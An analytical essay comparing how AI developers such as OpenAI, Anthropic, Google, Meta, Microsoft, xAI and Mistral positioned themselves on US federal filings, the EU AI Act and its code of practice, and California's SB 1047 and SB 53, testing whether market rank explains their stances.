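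Anthropic asked for the strictest testing. Its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) proposed that the law require external red teaming, in which outside experts attack a model to find its failures, before a developer releases any advanced system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could organise the testing. Developers would also register large training runs confidentially with their home government before starting them. Anthropic suggested a cutoff of 10^26 computing operations, about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

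In its filing, Anthropic came close to asking for a licensing rule. Under its proposal, once researchers had established a risk threshold, the release of any model that exceeded it without adequate safeguards would be halted while regulators reviewed the model. Anthropic didn't make clear who would order the halt, but if the government could, the proposal would effectively be a licensing rule.

Mandatory outside testing would probably have hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic at first. Anthropic had worked with an outside tester, the Alignment Research Center, since November 2022, and it told NTIA that people skilled at red teaming worked almost exclusively inside private AI laboratories. A company that already employed them could comply cheaply. But Anthropic also wanted good outside testing to exist before the law required it, and it asked for public money to develop better tests.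 These requests would be odd if Anthropic aimed to burden competitors, because both measures would have made compliance cheaper for them.

Anthropic was less keen on liability. It argued against making model developers solely responsible for harm, because the companies that build on a model and the people who use it control much of what happens. Laufer and colleagues' supply-chain model would predict roughly this position from any company that builds general-purpose models.

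Google, by contrast, wanted a "hub-and-spoke" system in which a central body such as NIST would advise the regulators of banking, health care and other sectors, "rather than a 'Department of AI'" (quoted in Newsio, 2023). The Washington Examiner pointed out that NIST has no power to enforce rules, so Google's hub could only have given advice unless Congress gave it more authority. Sector regulators mostly deal with how people use AI, not with whether a developer may release a model. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability*, Google accepted that audits and certifications could give some assurance but stressed how difficult they would be.

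These differences are easy to miss in the companies' general statements. For *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, Wei, Moulange and colleagues spent nine person-hours collecting such statements and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all supported some governance proposals, including evaluation by independent auditors. In their docket filings, the three companies disagreed about who should have the power to stop a model.

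In March 2024, Meta (2024) told the NTIA, on a separate docket about open-weight models, that open models lead to safer products, faster innovation and a larger market, and that American leadership depended on them. A licence is particularly awkward for a developer that gives its model away, because the developer cannot recall the copies if the government later withdraws permission. Axios (2024) described the docket as a chance for Meta and Google, which had promoted more open systems, to answer Microsoft and OpenAI, whose largely closed approach had shaped much of the discussion in Washington.

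### The case against licensing

Critics said that licences would protect the companies asking for them. The Washington Examiner reported that free-market advocates and some people in the industry thought a single AI agency would strengthen incumbents and make work harder for open-source developers. In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of lobbying to capture the regulators.

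Microsoft's blueprint gave the critics some support. Microsoft promised to share its specialised knowledge to help governments decide which models would need a licence and what an applicant must do to get one. Few people outside the companies could give governments the technical advice they would need. But an established company that helps to write the entry requirements can shape them to fit its own practices.

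Developers' positions in mid-2023 fit this charge reasonably well. OpenAI, ranked first, wanted licences, and Anthropic, ranked second, wanted something nearly as strict. Google, whose best model was well behind GPT-4, resisted. Meta, further back, became the main defender of open models. These filings alone would make rank look like a good predictor of stance.

Google was a huge established company, so on Stigler's account it should have welcomed a barrier against newcomers, but it opposed one. LeCun's accusation against Hassabis is also hard to reconcile with what Google asked the government to do. In addition, the companies' ranks lined up with their business models. OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to closed models, while Meta gave its models away, so the same filings also support a theory in which openness matters and rank does not. Filings from five companies at one date are not enough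 to separate the effect of rank from that of openness.

### The pause letter

If Fudenberg and Koh's race model is right, a follower should favor a pause that stops only the leader. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter that nearly proposed one. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. Every other developer could have kept training new systems until it matched OpenAI's GPT-4.

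Elon Musk signed the call for a six-month pause. He registered xAI in Nevada that same month and announced it in July, and the company released its first model in November, after the pause would have ended. Musk therefore backed a rule that would have delayed his future competitor without delaying his own company. The head of Stability AI, another developer that was behind in the capability race, also signed.

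Musk's signature on the letter fits the prediction about followers, but I would not put much weight on it. He had been warning about AI in public since at least 2014 and had helped found OpenAI partly because of those fears, so conviction explains his signature equally well. Many of the best-known signatories, such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, were academics with no model to promote. Google, Meta and Anthropic were the followers best placed to profit from a stalled OpenAI, and none of them endorsed the letter.

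The Center for American Progress (2023), a liberal think tank, cited the pause letter in its NTIA filing, alongside a 22-word statement from May that warned of a risk of extinction from AI. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the statement, which committed them to nothing, whereas the pause would have delayed OpenAI by at least six months. Signing only the statement may reflect self-interest, but someone who sincerely feared AI may also have thought a six-month pause pointless.

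### The 2025 filings

In early 2025, after revoking the previous administration's main AI order, President Trump wanted an AI Action Plan to secure American dominance in the technology. The White House invited comments on the plan until 15 March and received more than 10,000. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had released a strong open-weight model in January, and many of the replies discussed competition with China. Just Security, a law and policy forum, found that the submissions shared several themes, including export controls and federal preemption of state AI laws.

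OpenAI's 2025 filing dropped the company's 2023 licensing proposal, under which a developer would have needed permission to build its next model. The company instead proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government, overseen by the Commerce Department, in which developers would share what they knew in return for relief from state legislation. It counted 781 AI bills in the states that year.

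| Developer | Testing and disclosure | State AI laws | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Voluntary partnership with the federal government | Federal relief from state bills | Keep limits on China, and open more friendly markets to American AI |
| Anthropic | Government capacity to test American and foreign models for national security risks | No request for preemption | Tighter limits on advanced chips |
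| Google | Warned against broad disclosure duties | Preemption of state laws on frontier models | Lighter burdens on American cloud companies |

In 2025, Anthropic still wanted testing, but it no longer demanded that outside red teaming be a legal condition of release. It asked the White House to preserve the AI Safety Institute, a small federal body that tested models under voluntary agreements, and to build up the government's ability to test whether powerful models could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Google argued, as Anthropic had in 2023, that a model's developer often cannot see or control what other people do with it and should not be blamed for it.

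Meta's main concern was again open-weight models, which it presented as essential to competing with China. The plan the White House published in July encouraged open-weight models. Meta's later move to proprietary models gives it less reason to make that argument, so its future filings will be a decent test of whether its support for open weights depended on its business model.

Export controls are the clearest case in these filings of a rule that raises rivals' costs, because limits on chips directly hurt Chinese developers. All three companies in the table stood to gain from that as model developers, but they disagreed. Google also rents out computing power around the world, and the pending export rules would have restricted that business. Microsoft, which had an even larger cloud business, had publicly urged the administration in February to loosen the limits for friendly countries. Anthropic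 had no cloud business to protect. The companies' lines of business explain this split better than the quality of their models does.

In May 2025, Altman returned to the Senate and said he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down." Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his 2023 appearance, when he had urged Congress to create an agency to license and audit models. That agency would have had the power to require government approval before the release of powerful AI. Altman now said such a requirement would be "disastrous" for America's lead, *The Washington Post* reported.

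### The fight over state laws

On 22 May 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, which was more than most developers had asked for. Congress had passed no federal safety law to replace the state laws, so the bill would have left almost no rules specific to frontier models for the time being.

Anthropic opposed the moratorium on state AI regulation. In *The New York Times* in June, Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" and asked instead for a national transparency rule that would require developers to publish how they test their models and manage the risks. OpenAI's executives kept arguing against a patchwork of state laws. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were pressing the Senate to pass the moratorium. Some of that lobbying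 went through a trade association, and Microsoft's own position is somewhat unclear because its chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly warned that banning state regulation would hold the technology back.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, which state attorneys general and governors from both parties had opposed. Given who lobbied for the moratorium, this result is hard to explain if the side that spends the most on lobbying wins. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

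### Who moved, and whether their rank had

OpenAI changed its position the most, going from requesting a licensing rule to calling one disastrous. Its rank cannot explain the change, because it was first on the Epoch index in both mid-2023 and mid-2025.

Google opposed a licensing agency when it was behind. After it had risen to second place and nearly caught up, it asked the federal government to override state AI laws. This doesn't fit the critics' theory, under which Google should have become more supportive of regulation as its models improved.

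Anthropic instead fell from second to third, and was the only one of the three developers to publicly fight the moratorium. The leader and its partner had asked for the most regulation in 2023, but in 2025 Anthropic did, while trailing the leader by a modest margin. It was back at the front within a year.

Some of the movement was surely political. Companies write for the officials who will read them, and a request for licensing would have been strange to send to the Trump White House in March 2025. That could explain why OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for less than before, but not why OpenAI moved so much further, or why Anthropic used political capital to oppose a measure that the president's party had written. The race had also tightened since 2023. In Bova and colleagues' model, a leader with a smaller lead has more reason to want a binding rule, so OpenAI moved in the opposite direction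 from the one the model predicts.

Who would bear the burden of a rule is a better explanation. In 2023, licensing was a proposal with no bill behind it, and it would have applied to models that nobody had yet built. In 2025, there were actual state bills, some of them aimed at the largest developers, including OpenAI. A company can favour a hypothetical rule that may slow its rivals and oppose an actual one that will cost it money, even if neither its rank nor its view of the danger has changed. But this also doesn't easily explain Anthropic's position, since the same bills would have covered it. Anthropic seems more likely to have acted from conviction, or from a wish to be known as the careful company.

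### How far to trust a public comment

All of this relies on filings that companies wrote to persuade officials. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied such documents on a much larger scale in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They gathered 40 AI-related federal dockets from ten agencies, keeping only those that led to some government response. From 13,698 comments, they removed attachments under two pages, near-identical submissions from mass campaigns and files without usable text, which left 2,664. Most of what they removed was short attachments, about 80% of them from individuals, so the sample is skewed towards organisations.

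The researchers wanted to test whether companies flood regulators with technical material that nobody else can match, a worry called "information capture." They used a language model to extract every citation and informal reference, checked its accuracy against documents they had labelled by hand, and sorted the sources into research, legal material, government resources and websites. They classified each commenter by type, such as business, university or civil society group.

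Tran and colleagues found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, after accounting for comment length. Universities, governments and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. Preprints and peer-reviewed articles each made up about half of the cited research. All groups cited their own work, but a few organisations accounted for more than half of the self-citations. The researchers found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

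The word "alone" matters because companies also have lobbyists, meetings and donations. A citation count also doesn't show who produced the sources. Roughly forty of the fifty references in Altman's written Senate testimony lead to OpenAI's own web pages or research. Although testimony is different from a docket comment, this example shows that a document with many references can still rely mostly on its author's own claims. The study also treats business as one category and measures the evidence commenters cited rather than the rules they wanted, so it can't show whether leaders and followers ask for different rules.

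Earlier studies reviewed by Tran and colleagues had mixed findings on whether comments influence rules. Some found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. Another, covering 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, found that in about two-thirds of the cases where agencies referred to comments, they did not change the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, which helps a rule survive in court. OpenAI did not get the licensing agency it requested in 2023 or, in the summer of 2025, the preemption it requested that year. Its filings are good evidence of what it was willing to request in public but weak evidence of what it expected to get.

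## Europe's AI Act and its code of practice

Europe offers two tests of whether a developer's rank predicts its stance, one on a law while developers could still weaken it and one on a voluntary code for complying with that law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The elected Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, then negotiated it for more than two years. In 2023, OpenAI could ask for licences in Washington without facing a bill that would impose them, while legislators in Brussels were already amending the AI Act. The code of practice followed in July 2025.

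The Commission's first draft regulated AI by its use. A system that screened job applicants, for example, would count as high-risk and need an assessment before anyone could sell it. The draft left out general-purpose models, which have no fixed use. In 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed duties for the companies that make these models, and the largest American developers objected.

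### What the American developers asked for

Much of the evidence comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence and obtained many of the companies' papers through freedom-of-information requests. The group wants stricter rules, so its account of who won deserves some caution, but the papers show what the companies asked for.

According to Schyns (2023) in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, Google told the Commission in July 2022 that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk." Google wanted the duties to fall on companies that adapt a model to a risky task. Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which was next to chair the Council, that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI. It argued that a toolmaker that does not know what a tool will be used for cannot meet requirements designed for particular uses.

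OpenAI made a similar case in a seven-page paper of September 2022, which *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) made public. OpenAI opposed an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. The text that Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include that amendment. Some of OpenAI's other requests had a safety rationale. For instance, it wanted to be able to fix a dangerous fault without waiting for officials to reassess the system.

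OpenAI, Google and Microsoft wanted nearly the same thing in 2022. Their place in the supply chain can explain this, as Laufer and colleagues' model would predict, but their rank cannot. Rules on the companies that adapt models would have raised costs more for the developers' customers than for rival developers. A European association of small technology firms advised its members not to sign an industry letter against the new duties, and Schyns argues that leaving general-purpose models out of the Act would have shifted compliance work onto such firms.

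OpenAI and Microsoft seemed less supportive of regulation in Europe than in America. In May 2023, the month he asked the Senate for licensing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the warning. In its American blueprint that month, Microsoft called for outside experts to test powerful models before release. But in the autumn, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), Microsoft asked European governments to delete the Act's references to independent experts.

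This is not necessarily hypocrisy, because OpenAI proposed licensing only future models above a capability threshold, while Parliament's text covered every foundation model (the negotiators' term for a large model that others can adapt to many uses). A company could reasonably want a strict rule for a few models and no rule for the rest. Microsoft's request to drop independent experts is harder to defend this way, because it concerned how to check models rather than which models to check.

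In October 2023, the American companies disagreed about a special tier that negotiators were considering for the most capable models, with regular checks by outside auditors. Microsoft asked negotiators to regulate only the most capable models. Google asked them to reject the tier, which it compared to regulating how a car is made instead of crash-testing it. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) had just ranked Google second to OpenAI, so Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, was more willing to accept the tier than OpenAI's closest competitor was.

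Despite appearances, that doesn't support the critics' theory, because the tier would have covered GPT-4, the model Microsoft was reselling, and spared weaker models. A company trying to burden OpenAI's rivals would want the opposite. One estimate at the time put about ten providers in the tier, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, so it would not have given any of them much advantage over the others. Meta sent governments a 134-page table of proposed changes to the Act.

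### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

The most effective opposition may have come from two much smaller companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Former Google and Meta researchers had started Mistral in spring 2023, and its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022. Aleph Alpha, a German developer outside the eight compared here, met with ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023. The company argued in lobbying papers that the law should regulate applications rather than models, as Google and Microsoft had argued a year earlier.

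O's view changed with his job. As a minister in 2022, he said that Europe needed more regulation of AI, even if that meant having different rules from America. In 2023, when he was an adviser to Mistral and held shares in it, he wrote that Parliament's rules for foundation models would in effect prohibit European language models.

On 9 November, at a technical meeting of the Council, several governments opposed any regulation of foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early (Taylor Wessing, 2023). Taylor Wessing, a law firm, attributed the reversal by Germany, France and Italy to pressure from national AI companies. The three governments then circulated a paper proposing, initially without sanctions, "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" (quoted in Table.Media's *Berlin, Paris and Rome only want self-commitment for foundation models*,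 2023). Under their plan, the law would cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model behind it (Meyer, *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, 2023).

It is uncertain how much of this the start-ups caused. The governments had their own reasons to want a national AI industry, and ministers may repeat a company's argument because they already agree with it. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) also cites a journalist's account that Google and Microsoft lobbied less towards the end because Mistral was doing their "dirty work." After Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral in February 2024, some members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. The timing is suspicious, but Mistral had enough reason of its own to oppose the duties.

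### Where the final threshold fell

The negotiators agreed in December 2023 to divide general-purpose models into two groups. All developers of these models must document them and adopt a copyright policy, which is mainly a transparency rule, though developers of open models are exempt from some of the paperwork. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must also test it, manage its risks, secure it and report serious incidents, so for these models the Act is an evaluation rule.

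Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 had used about twice the threshold amount of computation, and Corporate Europe Observatory counted it as the only system above the threshold in March 2024. The stricter duties therefore fell first on OpenAI, which had led in 2023, and not on Mistral or Aleph Alpha. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the final law "perfectly manageable for us," and Aleph Alpha's chief was also satisfied.

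Followers did not stay exempt for long, because the threshold is fixed and training runs kept growing. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. Releasing the weights did not exempt the model, because the exemption for open models does not apply to those with systemic risk.

According to the theory of raising rivals' costs, a follower should welcome a rule that binds only the leader. Mistral and Aleph Alpha got something close to that and were content with it, but Aleph Alpha had asked that models not be regulated at all, and the governments that championed the two companies opposed even the tier for the most capable models. Perhaps the two start-ups expected to need as much computation as those models within a few years. They may also have opposed all the rules as a bargaining position.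 In either case they were trying to keep their own costs down, as OpenAI and Google were, and opposition to the duties was common at both ends of the ranking.

### What signing the code commits a developer to

The Act's duties are broad, so independent experts drafted a code of practice that turns them into specific measures. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models took effect. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every developer of such models, while the third, on safety and security, applies only to the few whose models pose systemic risk.

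Under one commitment in the safety chapter, a developer must decide who in the company oversees risk, who owns each risk, who monitors and supports that work, and who checks it independently. The developer must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026).

Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act applies to companies whether or not they sign. For companies that sign, the European Commission promised to focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code, which makes its demands easier to predict. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that refuses must show by other means that it complies with the Act, which is less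 convenient, and it loses goodwill. However, signing may commit a company to more than the law requires.

A signature is also weak evidence that a company supports the Act. Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025) reports that on 3 July 2025 Mistral joined more than 45 business leaders in asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years. Within a month, with the Act still going ahead, Mistral had chosen the easier way to comply by signing the code.

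### Who signed

The table lists each developer's rank on 30 June 2025, what it asked for during the negotiations, and its position on the code. The signatures come from the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A dash marks a missing rank or position.

| Developer | Rank, mid-2025 | Position on general-purpose models, 2022–2023 | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | Opposed treating them as high-risk | Signed in full |
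| Google | 2 | Opposed treating them as high-risk; opposed the top tier | Signed in full |
| Anthropic | 3 | – | Signed in full |
| xAI | 4 | – | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Mistral | 5 | Lobbied against binding duties | Signed in full |
| Meta | 6 | Sought changes to dozens of provisions | Refused |
| Microsoft | 7 | Opposed a separate section, then accepted rules for the most capable | Signed in full |
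| Cohere | – | – | Signed in full |

Meta gave the fullest reasons for refusing to sign. It said the code restricted innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (quoted in Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*). It also complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act. Meta had opposed the code for months. In early 2025, its chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*.

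xAI said in a post on X that it supported AI safety, but it called the copyright provisions an overreach and considered other parts harmful to innovation. Google, which had also hesitated over the drafts, signed while warning that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe. Anthropic was more enthusiastic and said that the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability.

The top three developers all signed the full code, as the critics' theory would predict, but so did Mistral, Microsoft and Cohere. Meta, the only developer to refuse entirely, ranked between Mistral and Microsoft. xAI rejected two of the three chapters, by which time Grok 4 had moved it up to second place. It would have been hard to predict from rank alone that Meta and xAI would be the exceptions.

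Size does not explain the pattern either. It could explain why Meta declined and Mistral signed, since Meta has enough lawyers to demonstrate compliance on its own and a small company probably has more use for a ready-made template. But Google and Microsoft could also have managed without the code, and they signed it. Open weights do not explain the pattern, since Mistral released many open models and still signed. Some followers can sign the full code without having to do much about the safety chapter, because they have no model above the systemic-risk threshold.

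Copyright may have mattered more than safety, at least for xAI, which accepted the safety chapter. Meta had told negotiators in 2023 that the Act was the wrong place to regulate copyright. But Google and Microsoft had made similar complaints, so the companies differed in how much they were willing to give up over the issue.

### After enforcement began

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The Act does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model, but the Commission's power to keep a model off the market makes the Act somewhat like a licensing rule.

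The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, infers in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects developers either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, Meta gained less than it might have hoped by refusing to sign, because officials will measure it against the code anyway.

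Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has questioned the two leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, about safety incidents, even though both signed the code. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the matter the rules' first test. The code's first year of enforcement has begun badly for the two companies if they had hoped it would mainly burden their rivals.

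None of the eight developers had changed its position on the code by early September 2026, when the Commission's list showed 21 full signatories. Only small companies had disappeared from the list since the previous summer. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, the French president's initiative, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms. It is weaker evidence than the code because, according to a French safety group quoted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), it lacked enforcement power.

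Neither Meta nor xAI changed its position when its rank changed. Meta had nearly caught up with the leader by mid-2026 and still had not signed, and xAI drew level with OpenAI that August without signing the two chapters it had rejected. This is only modest evidence that a company's convictions or business model decide its stance, because a company that has publicly refused a code has little reason to reconsider each time it releases a better model.

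Meta's move towards closed models has not led it to sign the code either, although *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company had not said whether it would publish Muse Wonder's weights. If Meta keeps refusing to sign while selling closed models near the front of the race, neither its rank nor its openness will explain its refusal.

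## California's two safety bills, 2024 and 2025

A developer may reject a safety rule because it finds the rule too strict or because it wants no rule at all. Two California bills come close to an experiment that separates these reasons. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a strict bill. In 2025 he introduced SB 53, a mild bill covering the same kind of model. A developer that objected only to strictness should have opposed the first and supported the second.

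### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The computing threshold matched the cutoff Anthropic had suggested to the NTIA in 2023 and was well above what GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 had used. The bill therefore targeted the next generation of models, which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had the money to build. Mistral and Cohere were probably too small for the bill to affect them.

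Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down, and publish a safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

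The shutdown duty worried people who work with open-weight models, but the final bill applied it only to copies the developer controlled.

If a violation caused injury or property damage, or threatened public safety, the attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model whose training computation cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million, so the companies that spent the most on training risked the largest fines. Courts could also have awarded damages. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared its safety plan with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

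The annual audits make SB 1047 an evaluation rule, though it came close to licensing. The June draft would have required developers to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before release, starting in 2028, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators. The committee denied that this was a state licensing system. The final text did not require a certificate, but the attorney general could still have asked a court to stop a dangerous release.

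### The companies that opposed it

On 21 August 2024, a week before the Assembly voted, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security and a patchwork of state laws would weaken America's lead. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024)). He was nearly right, because although OpenAI questioned whether state agencies had the expertise to oversee safety plans, it didn't call any of the duties unworkable.

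That preference was consistent with OpenAI's 2023 request for federal licensing, but seven months after this letter the company proposed only a voluntary federal partnership. So its objection to SB 1047 was probably about more than whether the state or federal government should regulate AI.

Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment," The Markup reported in *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Microsoft also sent lawmakers a long letter, and The Markup counts the company among the bill's opponents.

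Meta's objections were more specific. In a June letter, its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* describes an August amendment under which researchers who spent less than $10 million adapting an open model would not count as its developer, so the original developer could have faced claims over versions it had never seen. This was a greater concern for Meta than for companies that keep their models on their own servers, because those companies have much more control over what customers do with them.

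Many smaller companies also opposed the bill, even though it burdened only their largest competitors. More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter against it with Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in many AI companies, wrote that the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles." Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, said it "might protect the Big Tech" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*).

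Their main argument was that start-ups build on free models such as Llama, which Meta might stop releasing if it became liable for them. That is plausible, and it means a rule can hurt companies it exempts. But Google, Meta and Microsoft fought the bill, which is hard to explain if it protected large technology companies.

### What Anthropic asked for

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill but would if legislators made all the changes it proposed. It wanted the state to require safety plans without dictating their contents, and to make developers share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. The table compares some of its requests with the amended bill and with SB 53 a year later.

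| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, final text |
|---|---|---|
| Let developers decide what their safety plans contain | Partly: plans had to meet a standard of reasonable care | Yes |
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Yes, but another agency took over some of its powers | No such regulator |
| Count the quality of a safety plan when deciding liability | Yes | No comparable liability rule |
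| Drop the duty to charge all customers uniform prices | Yes | No such duty |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | No | No such duty |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents, up from 72 hours | No | Yes, but 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Remove whistleblower protection for contractors | No | Yes |

Wiener's August amendments also removed criminal penalties for perjury (*Explainer-Big Tech wants AI to be regulated*). The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog said the changes left the bill with "a little less teeth" (*CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*).

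On 21 August, the day OpenAI wrote to oppose the bill, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but added that it was "not certain of this." Anthropic described the amended bill as halfway between the original and the version it had wanted, and did not ask Newsom to sign it. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, said Anthropic had "waffled." Anthropic's final position seems to have been cautious support.

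Anthropic had also softened its position since 2023, when it told the NTIA that the law should require outside testing before release. Responding to a specific bill, it worried that badly designed audits would distract from safety.

The request about safety plans is the best evidence that Anthropic's position was self-interested. The company called itself a pioneer of such plans, so it stood to gain if courts measured competitors against them. Dropping the identity checks, as it also requested, would have helped cloud companies, including two of its investors, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet. But most of the other changes it requested would have lowered costs for every developer the bill covered, including OpenAI, and a company trying to raise its rivals' costs would have had little reason to ask for them.

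### Musk's support and the governor's veto

In the week of the final votes, Elon Musk said that California should pass the bill, though he called it a "tough call" (quoted in Fortune (2024)). xAI had released its first model only nine months earlier. Musk was speaking for himself, and a public statement took little effort, but his company expected to train models large enough for the bill to cover. xAI had not published a safety plan, so it would have had more work to do than OpenAI or Google. Rivalry with OpenAI may have influenced him, but the bill was a poor way to hurt OpenAI because it would have burdened xAI at least as much.

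Both chambers passed SB 1047 by large majorities, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024) did not accept OpenAI's argument that only the federal government should act, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted." He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. His first objection implied regulating more developers, which would have moved some of the burden from the leaders to companies behind them.

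### What survived in SB 53

Newsom convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. The next month Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow their recommendations and presented it as a transparency measure for the largest AI companies (Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

The bill became even milder before it passed. Over the summer it still required annual outside audits from 2030. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), later amendments removed the audits, cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the annual revenue threshold for the full duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also narrowed the definition of some reportable incidents to cases where someone is harmed.

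SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer above both thresholds must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model. It must also send the state summaries of any risk assessments of models it uses internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 does not require the audits and sets no limit on a model's risk, so it is a transparency rule.

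Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the version without audits came out. Its endorsement is therefore evidence that it supported a transparency rule, but little evidence of whether it would have accepted compulsory audits. In 2024 it had told Newsom that transparency alone would let companies declare weak safety practices and face only public disapproval. SB 53 goes a little further than transparency alone, since the state can fine a developer for breaking its own plan.

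In its letter of support, which the committee reprinted, Anthropic said that the bill would formalise practices that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed. It also warned that, without a law, competition could push developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. There is a similar reason for a binding rule in Fudenberg and Koh's race model. A company could also make this argument because it already pays for such practices and wants its competitors to pay too.

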